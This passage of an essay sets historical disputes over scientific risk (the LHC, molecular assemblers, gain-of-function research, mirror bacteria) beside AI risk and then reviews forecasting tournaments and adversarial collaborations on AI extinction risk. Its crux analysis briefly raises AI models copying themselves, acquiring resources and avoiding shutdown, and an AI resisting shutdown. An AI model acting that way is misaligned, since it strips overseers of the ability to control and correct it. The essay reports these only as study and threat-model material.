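The overall chance of catastrophe is the sum of two products. The first is the report's own figure multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second product is then one in a million, so the overall estimate is about a thousand times higher than the report's.

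Serious flaws in scientific work are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Nuclear weapons designers, who knew the stakes, expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

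One of the safety arguments for RHIC, that the Earth had survived billions of years of cosmic rays, was flawed. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing even if planets often blew up. They repaired the argument by using the Earth's formation date. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. As far as anyone knows, the original conclusion was still right.

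Ord and colleagues started from the loss society might accept from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). If that was 1,000 expected deaths, and the Earth then had 6.5 billion people, the chance that the safety argument was seriously flawed, multiplied by the chance of a disaster that killed everyone if it was, had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster if there was an error would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

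This is also the weakest part of their case, because nobody knows how to estimate P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A physicist might say that the chance of a black hole destroying the planet would be one in a billion even without Giddings and Mangano's work. The second product is then one in a trillion, which is too small to change a report's figure of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues would reply that such confidence needs its own argument, which might also be flawed. They accept that further independent arguments reduce the problem, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for providing three.

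They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and reports should be taken at face value, the estimate in the example still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million. The formula does rule out taking an extreme figure literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, even if its conclusion is correct.

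Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed hardly changes a moderate estimate, and most estimates of AI risk are moderate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects comparisons between worries about AI and worries about fantastically unlikely events, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. An estimate of 20% becomes 19%, but a sceptic's 0.12% becomes 1.1%, about nine times higher, and a near-certain 99% becomes 90%. The sceptic and the person at 99% could both object to the fallback figure of 10%, but each would need a second argument to replace it.

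### Self-replicating nanotechnology

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules in place one at a time. He also warned that an assembler that fed on living matter and copied itself without limit might consume the whole biosphere, a scenario that became known as grey goo.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that there was nothing to fear because assemblers were impossible. He reasoned that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine that controlled all of them would need more tiny fingers than there is room for. He added that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler and several co-workers replied that they had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which make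 a cell's proteins, already build molecules precisely without them.

After two open letters from Drexler, the exchange ended in December 2003 with a set of statements and replies in a chemistry magazine. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced it as a debate about a fundamental question. By then the two had moved a little closer. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, points out that Smalley now agreed that an assembler could use something like enzymes or ribosomes as tools. But Smalley added that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and Drexler had in mind machines that worked without it. Each accused the other of damaging public support for nanotechnology.

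No experiment could decide between Drexler and Smalley, because nobody had an assembler or knew how to make one. The New Atlantis (2004) declared that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas, but many chemists still considered assemblers a fantasy. Smalley died in 2005. Research money went mainly to new materials and smaller electronics, and Drexler had by then written that useful molecular factories wouldn't need to replicate in the wild, so grey goo wasn't the main worry. The exchange lasted two years and ended in what Beauchamp calls a natural death, in which a dispute fades without being resolved. The minority who believed in assemblers were never refuted, and they lost mostly because others stopped arguing with them.

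### Gain-of-function virus research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. Most of it is routine, but some experiments make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin published papers describing how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. Critics feared that such a virus would escape and start a pandemic, or that someone would copy the work to start one deliberately. Supporters said the research would show which mutations to watch for in wild viruses and help with vaccines.

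The two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory did this kind of work. The following year, Fouchier published an estimate of about one pandemic every 33 billion years. His figure is the kind that Ord and colleagues warn about, because the chance that it rests on a mistaken assumption about how accidents happen is far larger than 1 in 33 billion.

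No experiment has closed this gap. The most obvious evidence would be a long record of accidents with enhanced viruses, but everyone is trying to prevent those accidents. Governments and researchers have relied on procedures instead. Flu researchers voluntarily paused their experiments for a year in 2012. The American government stopped funding some of the experiments in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017 with case-by-case review. It wrote broader rules in 2024, then ordered those rules replaced in May 2025.

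The replacement came out in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This covers work on any biological agent that has a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. Borderline projects can still get funding after a review that includes an independent outside body. Institutions that break the rules can lose eligibility for up to five years. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and noted that it prohibits work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

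After 14 years, the critics have won on American federal funding but haven't persuaded their opponents. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) write that well-meaning and informed people often couldn't agree because questions of risk and benefit are questions of value. The two microbiologists were among the first members of the American government's biosecurity advisory board and watched many of these debates. Their explanation seems incomplete, because people whose estimates of how often a pandemic will happen differ by a factor of three million disagree about facts as well as values. Imperiale and Casadevall also blame loose language. The same term covers both harmless routine laboratory work and the creation of a new pathogen, and the confusion has led to accusations of perjury in Congress.

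### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Some biologists wanted to build one, partly to make mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis had proposed mirror life as a contained system that wouldn't interact with other life. At a workshop in 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended that America's National Science Foundation fund the first steps. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the synthetic biologist John Glass told Ornes. Glass also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist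 attended.

Five years later, Church and Glass were among 38 scientists who said nobody should build a mirror bacterium. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other microbes that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it either. The scientists couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species. The ability to build a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away.

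Most of the 38 were sceptical at first. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who had been studying the risk, described it to the microbiologist David Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping Relman would find a flaw in the reasoning. Relman took it to ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but Ornes reports that none of them could find one. The immunologist Timothy Hand first thought that the body can make antibodies against any shape. He then looked at the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect an invader and seize it, and found that those depend on handedness too.

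Agreement about mirror cells came in less than two years. UNESCO recommended a moratorium on making them, large charities such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refused to fund work leading to them, and a footnote in the American policy of July 2026 includes them in its ban, as Wain-Hobson notes. Imperiale and Casadevall say that, as far as they know, the consensus of the expert meetings held since the warning is that the risks far outweigh the benefits.

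It probably helped that some of the people giving the warning were criticising their own research programme, which made them more credible than outside critics would have been. It probably also helped that they had little to give up, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on that work. Much of the early investigation received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks. But the funding doesn't easily explain Glass's change of mind, which meant seeing 20 years of work as a possible cause of disaster.

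A minority of scientists disputes the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones, and compared the warning to banning the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and wants to develop mirror ribosomes to produce medicines. Katarzyna Adamala, who once shared a grant to explore mirror life, would stop research just short of mirror ribosomes, because the steps from there to a living cell would be fairly easy.

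The most detailed dissent is mathematical. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a preprint from May 2026, uses models of competing microbes to argue that mirror organisms would be short of food they could digest and that their widespread establishment is "highly unlikely". In the simplest model in the supplement, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues derive the condition for a few mirror cells to spread among natural ones:

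mirror uptake rate ÷ mirror death rate > natural uptake rate ÷ natural death rate

A mirror cell that takes up nutrients half as fast as a natural one can still spread if it dies at less than half the rate. Six scientists, several of whom had signed the 2024 warning, used this point in their reply to the preprint, *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They point out that mirror bacteria lose in the main models where both kinds die equally fast, but that the preprint's own models allow an invasion when predators kill only the natural kind. They say that most bacterial deaths in surface seawater, living soil and animal bodies come from causes that, like these predators, would spare mirror bacteria.

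The critics have a good case on the mathematics, since theirs matches the supplement's. The biological question is still open but much narrower than the one Ellington and the 38 started with. Both sides now need to know how much of the death rate of bacteria in nature depends on handedness, and how short of nutrients mirror bacteria would be. Researchers can investigate this without building a mirror bacterium. *Microbial Primer*, a short review from October 2026, suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients, which is the same mismatch in reverse, and testing which predators and immune responses depend on handedness.

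### How the cases compare with AI risk

Four features explain much of the difference between these disputes: whether anyone could test the danger safely, whether the two sides shared a theory, who would suffer if things went wrong, and how much money was at stake.

| | Safe tests | Shared theory | Who bears the harm | Commercial stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, with feeble bacteria and mice | Mostly | Laboratory staff first, then the public | Small in 1974, large by 1980 |
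| Large Hadron Collider | Nature had run similar collisions | Yes, with some untested parts | Everyone | Almost none |
| Nanotechnology | No, nobody had a machine to test | No | Everyone | Funding for more ordinary nanotechnology |
| Gain-of-function research | Only partly, as the disputed experiment is itself the hazard | On virology, but not on accident rates | Everyone | Small, mostly grants and careers |
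| Mirror bacteria | Indirect ones | Mostly, except on ecology | Everyone, and other species | Small so far |
| AI | Yes for present systems, no for far more capable ones | No | Everyone | Enormous |

AI research, like early recombinant DNA research, raises both safety concerns and commercial hopes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between the two from the first gene-cloning experiments onwards. AI companies can also test weaker systems before they build stronger ones, much as biologists worked with the K-12 strain of *E. coli*. Biologists had good reasons to think that a gene in K-12 would be about as harmless as it looked, provided that everyone kept to K-12 or something like it. Tests of weaker AI systems offer less assurance, because AI research aims to produce more capable systems, where the results may no longer hold.

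The dispute over the LHC resembles the one over AI in that the worst outcome would leave nobody alive to learn from it. But physicists could point to cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and there is no equivalent evidence about the safety of superhuman machines. The physicists also had a theory that their critics mostly accepted, and could base three separate arguments on it. No AI company has an argument for the safety of such machines that is nearly as good as the physicists' argument from the survival of white dwarfs.

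AI resembles nanotechnology in lacking a theory and, for superhuman systems, anything to test. Drexler and Smalley argued about nanotechnology for two years, and nothing forced either to change his mind. The first few decades of the debate about superintelligence were rather similar. The nanotechnology dispute faded because nobody was making progress towards assemblers, so the AI dispute is very unlikely to fade in the same way while AI systems keep improving.

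The dispute over gain-of-function research is probably the closest match to the one over AI risk. In both fields, people defend risky work as preparation for the danger it could cause. Qualified people also give risk estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, and they use the same words for different things. If AI follows this pattern, governments will impose, relax and replace rules for many years while experts keep disagreeing. The large sums invested in AI would make regulation harder than it was in virology, where researchers had no shareholders.

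People who want a halt to superhuman AI prefer the comparison with mirror bacteria because some of the scientists working toward such bacteria raised the alarm before any existed, much as Hinton and Bengio have raised the alarm about AI. However, those scientists were asking their colleagues to give up one speculative method of making drugs, whereas a halt would require AI companies to give up the product they exist to build and would deprive the public of its benefits.

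These five cases are poor grounds for expecting AI to be another false alarm. Recombinant DNA is the only one in which experiments showed that the danger was exaggerated. The argument against the collider failed on theoretical grounds, nobody has built an assembler or a mirror bacterium, and the dispute over enhanced viruses is unresolved. The cases are also subject to a selection effect like the one Tegmark and Bostrom found, because nobody would be compiling them if one of the worst fears had come true.

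The speed of agreement depended surprisingly little on the quality of the tests. Biologists had excellent tests for recombinant DNA and took eight years to agree, but they reached broad agreement on mirror bacteria in under two years with no direct test. This was possible because they only had to agree on what to do. Someone who puts the chance of a mirror catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both see that a slightly cheaper way of making proteins isn't worth the risk. Concerned and sceptical AI researchers could similarly agree to give up particular things that one side considers dangerous and the other considers not very useful, without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

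## Experiments in which people debated AI risk

A policy of waiting until experts agree depends on something leading them to agreement. Debate is the obvious possibility, and the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies prediction, has tested it twice. Both times it paid people who disagreed about AI risk to discuss it with each other and recorded how their probability estimates changed.

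### The persuasion tournament

The first test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and also covered nuclear war, disease and climate change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce good shared predictions. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has the two numbers the wrong way round. They worked in four stages:

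1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged these teams into mixed ones.
4. Each team read another team's written reasons, and its members made their final forecasts.

Organisers can wait a year to reward accurate forecasts about next year, but they can't wait until 2100 to reward forecasts about that year. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. The tournament paid bonuses to participants who predicted these judgements well and gave persuasive written reasons.

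The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
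| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates differed most for AI and least for nuclear war, measured in percentage points. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. So part of the disagreement may have been about how fragile civilisation is, whatever the threat.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since they faced no embarrassment over forecasts for 2100. They also note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

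The overestimate suggests that these people had mostly been talking to others who agreed with them. The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because most people who worry about AI risk expect the danger to come from later systems. The lack of change in people's views doesn't prove bias either, since rational people with different priors can continue to disagree.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may not be evidence for the sceptics' view, because if most participants gave low estimates, someone with a low estimate could score well just by assuming that everyone else thought the same.

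Some participants blamed the format. In the comments under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details. Another had wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate. Other readers pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert figures therefore describe people who were willing to spend months forecasting existential risks and who may be quite unlike AI researchers in general.

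The way the question is asked can also greatly affect the answers. In a separate survey of the public, people who expressed the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views. But even a much smaller effect could explain a good part of the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

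### Scoring the first answers

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading:

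| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', so anyone unsure which group to trust on the speed of AI progress should have moved towards the experts. The combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 if the results were independent, but all four depended largely on the rapid improvement of language models, so the real figure is probably much closer to 4.

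The experts who forecast climate technology were not the ones who forecast AI, and they did worse than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth than the superforecasters.

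The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

The institute had hoped to use the early scores to judge whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risks, so neither camp can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. The institute could easily have missed a weak correlation, because there were only 38 questions, most were not about AI, and the participants' scores were close together.

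More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result would again favour the experts' view of AI progress, but it would not show whether such a system is likely to kill anyone.

### Eleven against eleven

The institute's second experiment was smaller and more intensive. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

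The organisers recruited 11 sceptical and 11 concerned people for an eight-week study in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

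Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks they also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

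Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
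| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from about 25 percentage points to 20. In odds, the concerned group's median fell from 333 times the sceptics' to 208 times, which is a much smaller change on the logarithmic scale used with Bayes' rule. The sceptics hardly moved. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, and excluding one person who corrected a typing error, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

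Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but this may have had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to talk about regulating AI. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about the policy response, including one whose estimate dropped from 60% to 30%. The study had no control group that followed the news for two months without debating, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the project.

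### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues looked at four possible reasons for the remaining gap: the two groups didn't understand each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, or they disagreed about something more basic than AI.

The evidence is moderately against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that killing everybody is hard and that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The sceptics knew the concerned participants thought that AI was improving quickly and that nobody knew how to give it reliably safe goals.

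A reader commenting on the institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned view left out one of the concerned group's main arguments, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. This mirrors the sceptics' own favourite argument, that many things have to go wrong for disaster to happen. People count the steps needed to depart from whichever outcome they think is normal, safety or disaster. Someone can repeat most of the other side's points without noticing this difference.

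### The search for cruxes

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, their views would converge by 2030. To test this, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by then. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would consider the risk if it happened.

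Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. The value of information is how much learning the answer would change a person's estimate, on average. The value of discrimination is how much closer two people's estimates would be, on average, after both learned the answer.

For an event to be a good crux, people must disagree about whether it will happen but agree about what it would mean for the risk. Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. The growth is a nearly perfect crux because in 2030 they will see whether it happened, and will then nearly agree about the risk.

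The participants' best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. This was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Later tests of AI systems already bear on this question.

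The study calculates the score for a typical pair, whom it calls Blake and Yael:

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers averaged these by multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root, which gives a shared probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then:

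0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point, or roughly 5%, less than the present gap of 22.7. The study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and puts the difference at 5.35%.

This convergence comes entirely from the case where the testers find nothing, in which Yael becomes a little less worried and ends up closer to Blake. If they find the dangerous abilities, the pair end up nearly eight points further apart than before. Blake was also harder to move than most sceptics. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

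The medians for some of the other questions show why cruxes were hard to find. In each cell, the concerned group's figure comes first and the sceptics' second:

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find the abilities described above | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
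| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are released | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. If alignment researchers, who study how to give AI the goals its makers intend, became much less worried, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. But the answer to this question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups, because both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds. In that case, the concerned would become more worried and the sceptics' estimates would stay the same.

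Participants also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave 43% and the median sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as proof that people could control AI well enough to profit from it.

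Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Citing growth figures is therefore probably an unproductive way to argue about the risk.

Better cruxes may exist. Two months isn't long to look for them, and nobody asked what participants would think if several alarming things happened together. But there are reasons to expect any single question about 2030 to do little to settle the disagreement. The forecast runs for another 70 years after that, and a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become worried. People may also interpret the same event differently. If told that an AI system had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine something that only technically met the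 definition.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450 and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

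The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a delay. AI might do nearly all thinking tasks but still need people for some important ones, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. Powerful AI might also exist but not be widely used, because it cost too much or because governments agreed to hold it back. The median sceptic gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

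One participant suggested a survey on a wider range of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in how people rate their own lives. The medians for at least one of them happening because of AI were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

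The similar totals of 40% and 30% are weak evidence that the groups agree. The sceptics' total comes mostly from their forecasts for after 2200, and nobody has a useful record of predicting that far ahead. The list of outcomes also includes both human extinction and widespread unhappiness, so the groups could give similar totals while expecting very different things.

The first row is more relevant to policy. The sceptics' 7.6% is about 60 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, although the two definitions overlap considerably. People who find extinction far-fetched may still think AI has a substantial chance of doing enormous damage within the lifetimes of today's children. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high", so they should get the same policy response.

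### Different ideas of what counts as evidence

The fourth explanation is that the groups disagree about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and rarely follows anyone's theory. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics applied this standard to the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

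The study also found that the concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Rosenberg and colleagues based this on what the participants wrote and didn't test whether the difference holds on other subjects. In the comments under the institute's summary, one reader asked whether the concerned trusted such arguments in general or only about AI, where they might be defending an idea they were attached to. Another thought the concerned had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen.

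A third possibility, from the same discussion, is that the argument for concern isn't good enough. If it fails to persuade intelligent people with a record of accurate forecasts, that is a reason to doubt it. This is a fair point, but the later scores weaken it, because superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the progress that actually occurred on the four AI tests, while experts had given it 24.6%.

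### Whether the participants were too extreme

The obvious objection to the second experiment is that the organisers chose people because they disagreed. People known for strong opinions may be unusually stubborn, and anyone who wanted to see convergence should perhaps have invited people with estimates between 1% and 10%.

Because of how the participants were chosen, 20% and 0.12% are not estimates of what experts in general think. The selection also left out people with intermediate views, who might have been willing to change their minds and whom both sides might have trusted.

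The objection does less to explain why the two groups failed to converge. The organisers did not choose the tournament's participants for extreme views, and those participants barely moved either. People picked for unusually high or low answers also tend to give more ordinary ones when asked again, because their first answers were extreme partly by chance. This should have brought the groups closer together, but the sceptics stayed where they were.

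The programme was also lopsided, since the sceptics had extra reading and sessions from people who thought the risk was serious. If anything, this gave the concerned side a better chance to persuade them. Policy debates also tend to involve people at the extremes, so a government that waits for agreement will be waiting for people much like these to agree.

With 22 participants, the study is too small to show how often debate about AI risk changes minds. But it shows that two months of well-organised, mostly polite argument between people who understood each other fairly well can leave a 20-point gap.

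### Arguing in public

Audience members have less invested in their opinions than participants do, so they might be easier to persuade. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. The share of the audience who agreed with the motion fell from 67% to 64%.

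By the rules of the series, the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won. But the change was small, and about two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. We can't tell from the totals how many people changed their minds, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The word "threat" was vague enough that someone who put the risk at 1% could have voted either way.

The two sides have had more success when they looked for things to agree on. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superhuman. That month Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues for expecting slow change. In November, people from both teams issued a joint statement. They agreed that AI will behave like an ordinary technology until far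 more general and capable systems exist, and that such systems would not be ordinary if they arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, that companies should be more open about what they build, and that governments should watch for any secret attempt to let AI rapidly improve itself.

They did not agree on whether such systems are likely to arrive soon, which is the main difference between the two essays. We also can't tell from the statement whether anyone was persuaded, because the writers may have held these views all along and nobody recorded their probability estimates beforehand. The statement has practical value because a government could require more openness from AI companies with the support of both teams, however likely each thinks extinction is.

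### Adversarial collaboration in psychology

Psychologists have used adversarial collaborations for longer, usually to settle disputes about experimental results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Few gave up their original theory, but some said they had learned under what conditions each side's findings hold.

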